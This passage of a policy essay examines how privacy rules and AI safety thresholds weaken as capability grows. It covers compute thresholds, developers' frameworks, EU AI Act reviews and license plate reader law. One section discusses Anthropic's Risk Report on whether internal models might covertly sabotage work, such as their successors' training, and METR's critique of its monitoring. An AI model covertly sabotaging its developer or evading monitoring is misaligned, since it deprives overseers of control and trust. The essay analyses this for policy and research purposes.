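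These arguments depend on knowing what competitors have done. Williams and colleagues point out that a company would have to establish what a rival's model can do and how well its safeguards work, usually without access to either. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether its own model had crossed the threshold that required them. A company under commercial pressure is also likely to overestimate its own precautions and underestimate its rivals'.

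Even with perfect information, lowering safeguards to a rival's level leaves the total risk of misuse unchanged only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. The risk of accidents still grows, because a second chatbot that occasionally gives its own customers dangerous medical advice exposes more people, however often the first one does the same.

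Williams and colleagues compare this with asbestos. In their example, a miner works in five mines, and exposure in any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each owner can truthfully say that the miner would have fallen ill without the dust from its mine. Some courts would still hold every owner liable. Williams and colleagues also find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor has had more fatal crashes.

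A baseline that moves with existing tools is easiest to justify for information, because a fact that is already easy to find does not become more dangerous when another source repeats it. It is harder to justify for safeguards, because it lets the least careful developer set the standard for all the others.

### A trial with 153 novices

Researchers can test whether a model adds anything to existing tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory that randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants tried tasks that together resemble the process of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

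The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. A pooled estimate put its success at a typical task at 1.4 times that of the internet group, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6 times. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of the time did not turn novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out a moderate benefit. The percentages for the core set represent about four people in one group and five in the other. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size could reliably detect a benefit only if AI raised completion above 20%.

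The result also comes from models available in the summer of 2025, when the novices did the work. The paper appeared the following February, and by December 2026 the models were well over a year old. A trial like this always describes models that developers have since replaced, because researchers need time to recruit people, run weeks of laboratory work and analyse the results. A company that cites the trial to show that a new model adds nothing is relying on the limits of older models.

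Researchers repeating the trial would have to decide what the control group may use. In 2025 many people still looked things up on the internet without AI. To work that way today, a control group would have to avoid the AI answers that search engines now display, which few people still do. If the control group could use free AI models instead, the trial would measure what the newest model adds to other AI. The researchers could then find no difference between the groups even if both were far more capable than the novices of 2025.

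### Judgments that rest on what a model cannot do

Developers also defend a model as safe because it cannot yet cause the harm in question. This defence depends on the model's present ability, so it no longer holds once the model improves enough to cause that harm.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) considers whether models that the company uses internally might sabotage its work, for instance by interfering with the training of their successors. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do such things unnoticed. Later claims concern whether the models have harmful tendencies and whether Anthropic's monitoring would stop them. Anthropic acknowledges that the covert capabilities might be stronger than it believes and that abilities might change suddenly as models grow.

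In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's evaluators Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples missing from the public version, they thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but removed nothing.

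Anthropic's policy anticipates this kind of reasoning. While a risk is merely plausible, the argument for safety can rely heavily on what models cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, Anthropic expects to add monitoring, code review, limits on models' access and evidence about their tendencies. This order is sensible if the company notices when the first argument no longer holds and has the other protections ready by then. Those protections can also fail unnoticed. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company had disclosed an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

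Noticing in time is getting harder because the tests are becoming too easy for the models. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its own hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks, because it had misread subtle instructions and, in an open-ended research task, concentrated on poor measures of success. That judgment is reasonable, but it rests on observed weaknesses that the next model may not have. According to the same commentary, Anthropic's own best task-based tests of research ability had also saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum for the tests to measure further progress.

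A company can also reword a threshold so that it depends less on ability. *Silent Revision* (2026), which examines undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, describes one threshold that at first applied to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development substantially. The later wording covers only a model that "has been used" in this way. A successful test could trigger precautions under the first version, but the later one applies only after the acceleration has happened.

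METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports on automated research show how soon an argument that a model is too limited to be dangerous may become outdated. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its February claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk from the models in use on 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, the public learned of it almost four months later from an outside reviewer.

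## Whether AI rules will weaken in the same way, and what could prevent it

As inference became cheaper, several privacy standards came to protect people less although nobody had amended them. The argument that AI rules will follow the same course has four premises:

1. The rule refers to something that growing capability changes, such as what is costly, common or already available.
2. That change lowers the protection people get.
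3. Nobody resets the reference in time.
4. No other safeguard makes up the loss.

The argument fails for any rule where one of these is false, and the rules differ a good deal.

| Rule | What it refers to | Effect as capability grows | Who can reset it | Other safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Katz* test, for phone location | Past cost of tracking, public expectations | Less protection until a court acts | Courts, which did | Company practice |
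| Public view rule, for plate readers | What anyone on the street can see | Less protection | Courts, nearly all of which have declined to | Some state laws |
| Practical obscurity | Effort of finding a record | Less protection in most cases | Courts, legislatures | Fees, restricted access |
| GDPR identifiability | Means reasonably likely to be used | More data covered | No reset needed | Not needed for coverage |
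| EU compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | Efficient dangerous models escape | European Commission | Power to designate models |
| California compute threshold | 10²⁶ operations | Efficient dangerous models escape | State legislature | None under the same law |
| SB 53 information exclusion | What is public outside foundation models | Less risk counted | State legislature | Chatbots do not count as sources |
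| OpenAI's biology threshold | Tools of 2021 | No loss | OpenAI | Not needed |
| OpenAI's adjustment clause | A rival's safeguards | Less protection if a rival is careless | OpenAI | Duty to announce the change |
| EU code, evaluation methods | State of the art | Stricter duty | No reset needed | Not needed |

The compute thresholds satisfy the first premise only if it is read loosely. Each threshold is a fixed number of operations, but legislators chose it because of what a model trained with that much computation could do, which changes over time. HIPAA's list of 18 identifiers has the same weakness. It takes no account of how easily someone could re-identify a patient, yet it protects patients only while the details left in a record are hard to trace back to them.

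Several rules become stronger as AI makes tasks easier. When a task becomes easy, the GDPR covers more data and the EU code requires better tests. Growing capability weakens a rule if companies escape a duty because something is easy to find or do, and strengthens it if they come under a duty for that reason. People who draft a rule can often choose between these forms, so weakening is not inevitable.

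### How long a reset takes

The Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants in June 2026, about ten years after Google received its first one. Google had put the data out of reach of these warrants 11 months before the ruling by moving it to users' devices, so a company's storage decision protected people before the Court did.

Courts are slow partly because they have to wait for someone to bring a suitable case, whereas a legislature can put a review date in the statute. *Article 112* of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission to assess the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses once a year, and gives it much longer to review the rest. The table below compares these intervals with the price of AI, assuming that the price of a given level of performance keeps falling fivefold a year, the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

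| Review | Interval | Fall in price over the interval |
|---|---|---|
| California's recommendation on definitions | 1 year | 5-fold |
| EU bans and high-risk uses, as the law requires | 1 year | 5-fold |
| The first such EU review, in practice | Almost 22 months | About 18-fold |
| EU high-risk areas and transparency duties | 4 years | 625-fold |
| The whole EU Act | 5 years, then every 4 | 3,125-fold, then 625-fold |

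Nobody knows whether prices will fall at that rate for so long. But if they do, a legislator who wanted to limit the change between reviews to a factor of two would need to review the rule about every five months.

The first annual EU review also relied on old evidence. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) followed on 20 May 2026. To look for gaps, officials reviewed 3,791 reported AI incidents, but these ran only to the end of May 2025, the month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. By June 2026, METR was already testing Claude Mythos 5.

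Officials excluded hypothetical incidents from the detailed analysis, and most of the member governments they consulted thought it too early to change the lists. The rules on enforcing the bans did not apply until August 2026, so there was little experience to learn from. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for a list of bans, since legislators should have some before they prohibit a product. It would be a poor way to update a rule against catastrophes, because there might be no evidence until a catastrophe happens.

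The review did identify one likely gap: AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission cannot add a ban alone, but legislators were already negotiating an amendment to the Act. They adopted it as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July, seven weeks after the review. It added two bans, according to the information page *Digital Omnibus on AI*, and postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, depending on the type of system. Legislators can therefore close a gap quickly when a suitable bill is already under negotiation, but they may also loosen a law when they reopen it.

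### Advantages and disadvantages of AI rules

AI rules have some advantages over the Fourth Amendment. They can include a review date, which the Amendment lacks, and they bind fewer organisations. Only a few companies can carry out the largest training runs, whereas 159 law enforcement agencies use plate readers in Virginia alone, according to a state survey reported by WHRO (2026), a public broadcaster. A regulator can question a few developers about each new model far more easily than a court can supervise thousands of police departments.

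Expert agencies can update rules without waiting for a defendant with a good case. The European Commission can adjust its compute threshold or designate a model that falls below it, though it had not changed the threshold by July 2026.

The circumstances that AI rules are written for can also change faster. Geofence warrants rose eleven-fold from 2018 to 2020, and each one required work by the police, a magistrate and Google. A more efficient training method can make a threshold too high as soon as developers adopt it, and they may not tell anyone.

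Companies also write many of the terms themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic decide what counts as a dangerous capability under their voluntary frameworks, and either can revise its framework without legislative approval. Companies can also use this power to increase protection. Google developed the three-stage procedure for geofence warrants with law enforcement officials, and later ended the practice by moving the data. But Google could do that without falling behind a rival in building better models. An AI developer that tightens its terms may lose customers or researchers to a company that does not, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both make some commitments depend on what competitors do.

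Courts are also less able to update AI statutes than the law on searches. A defendant can ask a judge to hold that a new police method is a search, even if no legislature has addressed it. Judges can interpret an AI statute, but they normally cannot replace an outdated number in it.

The argument from privacy law is therefore strongest for California's compute threshold, for exclusions based on what is already public, and for clauses that let a company follow a careless rival. It is weaker for the EU's threshold, because the Commission can respond without new legislation. It does not apply to a baseline fixed at 2021, though OpenAI could still change it.

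### Fixed dates, indexes and expiry clauses

Tying the baseline to a specific date stops small increases from adding up, but evaluators then have to reconstruct what people could do with the tools available then.

Critics object that a fixed baseline forfeits the benefits of progress. Norfolk's police have found missing people with license plate readers, and a rule that held them to the methods of 1791 would forbid this. The objection is strong against a rule that bans everything above the baseline, but much weaker if crossing the baseline only triggers scrutiny. *Chatrie* made police use of phone location records a search, which normally requires a warrant, but did not forbid it. An AI rule could use the tools of 2021 as the baseline for deciding which models need a full assessment, and then consider today's alternatives when deciding what safeguards to require. Developers would still bear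 the cost of assessing models that turn out to be harmless.

An indexed threshold changes by formula, so nobody has to remember to amend it. Suppose California lowered its threshold sixfold every year to keep up with better training methods. After three years, the threshold would be about 4.6 × 10²³ operations. If the computation needed for a dangerous capability had fallen tenfold a year, from 10²⁶ to 10²³, the threshold would be almost five times too high. If it had fallen only twofold a year, the threshold would be 27 times too low and would burden many harmless models. Both rates are within Epoch AI's range, so a formula could introduce errors as large as those it was meant to correct.

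Legislators could instead index the rule to the industry, for example by covering the ten largest training runs each year. This would require no estimate of efficiency and would keep the number of regulated models steady. But it would miss a small developer that reached a dangerous capability cheaply, and a model could drop off the list just because developers had trained ten larger ones.

A better index might measure what models can do. The rule would then apply to any model that, say, gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, however much computation its training took. Legislators chose to count operations because capabilities are hard to test, and that difficulty would return. Testing capabilities is probably still the right second step after a simple first filter such as the operation count, provided that someone other than the developer can order the test.

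Compulsory review takes little effort, but it guarantees only a report. Under Article 112, the Commission must propose amendments "if necessary", and legislators may reject them. An expiry clause puts more pressure on legislators, because the rule ends on a set date unless they renew it.

Who benefits from that pressure depends on what expires. When a surveillance power is due to expire, its supporters have to win a vote to keep it, as they did when the House voted to renew Section 702 in April 2026. Opponents got a debate but not the reforms they wanted. The opponents of an expiring protection only have to prevent a vote. For AI rules, it would therefore be safer to put expiry dates on exemptions than on duties. A model that is exempt because it adds little risk could lose the exemption after a year unless its developer shows that it still adds little risk. The drawback is repeated paperwork,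 even for models that nobody has found a way to misuse.

### Limits on retention, use and access

Other remedies restrict how people may use a technology, so they don't depend on an estimate of its capabilities. Virginia's law on license plate readers (Code of Virginia, *Use of automatic license plate recognition systems by law-enforcement agencies*) requires police to destroy the data after 21 days unless it is part of an ongoing investigation, prosecution or civil case. Retention limits in other states range from three minutes in New Hampshire to five years in Alabama, according to WYDaily (2025).

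At 2.5 matches a day, about the rate for the plaintiffs' cars in Norfolk, police would have about 50 records of a car under Virginia's retention limit and more than 4,500 under Alabama's. Under New Hampshire's, they could check a passing plate against a list of stolen cars but would have almost no history to search, however good their AI model was.

Still, as with any rule that permits a fixed quantity of data, police can learn more from those 50 records as inference improves. The limit covers data that the plate reader system collects or generates, which would include conclusions drawn by the system's own software. It less clearly covers conclusions that a separate model draws from pictures an officer has lawfully downloaded. In *Schmidt v. City of Norfolk* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia noted that the 21-day period does not prevent long-term retention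 of downloaded data.

The Virginia law therefore also controls use. Officers who search the database must record a username, the specific purpose of the search, the associated case or call number and, in a criminal investigation, the type of offence. Agencies must keep these logs for two years and audit their own use at least every 30 days. Deliberate misuse is a crime, and prosecutors cannot use evidence that police obtained by searching for a forbidden purpose. The police may not use the system to track people because of their lawful speech, regardless of what a model could infer about their politics.

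Compliance has been poor. WHRO analysed 200,000 searches from July to October 2025, covering nearly 150 agencies, and found that officers often gave broad or vague reasons. Virginia agencies also appeared to have broken the new rules by sharing data with 800 agencies in other states. WHRO could identify the vague reasons only because officers had to log them. But the law exempts the logs from Virginia's freedom of information act, so outsiders may find it hard to repeat the analysis. A model could check every entry for missing or implausible reasons at little cost, though officers could also use one to write plausible reasons.

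A ban defined by function forbids a use however cheap or common it becomes. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by indiscriminately copying faces from the internet or security footage. Clearview could not escape such a ban by showing that the photographs were public or that people had become used to face search. Article 5 also bans systems that use biometric data (measurements of a person's body or behaviour) to infer religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The biometric ban has an exception for some police uses, and it does not stop a broker from inferring the same things from someone's posts.

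The EU AI Act bars police from using biometric data to identify people remotely in public places in real time, except to find certain victims or missing people, prevent a serious threat, or locate a suspect in a serious crime. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that this narrow ban applies only if the system identifies people remotely, works in real time, operates in a publicly accessible space and is used for law enforcement. If any of these elements is missing, the system remains legal, though it generally counts as high-risk and is subject to additional duties.

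The limit to real-time use is the part of the AI Act's biometric identification ban most vulnerable to cheaper inference. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) notes that the Act treats identification from recordings separately. Suppose police film a political rally and run every face through a database overnight. A short artificial delay would not avoid the ban, but a whole night probably would. Searching a day's footage used to take so long that real-time identification was far more useful. Now the police could have nearly the same list of names by morning. Cheaper inference weakens a ban on one function by making a legal substitute almost as good, not by making the banned function itself cheaper.

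The exceptions take a lot of work to use. A member state must first pass its own law allowing them, and the police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system. A court or independent authority must approve each use beforehand, or receive a request within 24 hours in an emergency. Two qualified people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. These steps keep human work in the process, but they could delay the search for an abducted child. There is little evidence yet on how well the bans work. A year after they began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum reported in another post that no authority had announced any enforcement action.

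Requiring a warrant for each query would add some of that cost to American policing. The invented police department, which can compile a dossier for $2 and has $1 million to spend, can afford 500,000 dossiers without warrants. If each dossier required a warrant application that took an officer two hours at $50 an hour, the department could afford about 9,800. It would also need probable cause for each one. An AI tool could draft the application more cheaply, but a magistrate would still have to read it.

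Geofence warrants show how a warrant requirement can fail to limit searches. Google received more than 11,000 of them in 2020, so judicial approval did not stop the method from spreading. One warrant could cover everyone near a crime scene, and in *Chatrie* the officers then chose whom to examine further without returning to a magistrate. A warrant requirement restores the old practical limit on searches only if each warrant covers a particular person, or if police need new approval whenever they widen the search.

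Retention limits and warrants restrict organisations that hold data or operate a system, but they do little about the danger from a model that anyone can download. For such a model, the closest equivalent to a warrant is approval before release, because later restrictions cannot reliably control copies that people have already downloaded.

### Courts, legislatures and the choice of a baseline

Some critics accept that surveillance needs new limits but do not want judges to choose them. Fairbanks (2023), in *Eyes in the Sky*, argues that the Fourth Amendment was not meant for surveillance of whole cities and that the mosaic theory fits it badly. He thinks legislatures can better balance public safety against civil liberty, and he worries that they may not act if courts step in first. Justice Alito wrote in his *Chatrie* dissent that even after *Katz*, the Supreme Court had left primary responsibility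 for new investigative methods to legislatures.

Legislatures can set detailed rules that courts could hardly derive from the text of the Fourth Amendment, such as the Virginia law's 21-day limit, monthly audits and list of permitted purposes. Legislators can also decide how much convenience or safety to give up, and voters can remove them if they choose badly.

Virginia's experience does not support the fear that court action keeps legislatures from acting, though one state is weak evidence. In February 2025, Judge Davis allowed the lawsuit against Norfolk's cameras to proceed. The plate reader law took effect that July, while the case was still pending, and Norfolk cut its retention period from 30 days to 21. Congress, by contrast, has not banned government purchases of personal data, although no Supreme Court ruling clearly prevents a ban.

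When Davis ruled for the city in 2026, he wrote that states should be free to experiment within limits set by elected bodies, but that courts must remain "a steadfast backstop" and may not simply defer to those limits. In *Carpenter*, for example, a federal statute allowed police to obtain phone records with a court order that required less than probable cause, and the Supreme Court held that this was not enough.

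That division of work suits police surveillance, where a defendant can challenge an outdated rule. A court is unlikely to issue a similar ruling on a compute threshold that has become too high. Legislators who want a backstop for AI rules would have to write it into the statute, for example by specifying what the threshold becomes if the responsible agency doesn't review it by a given date.
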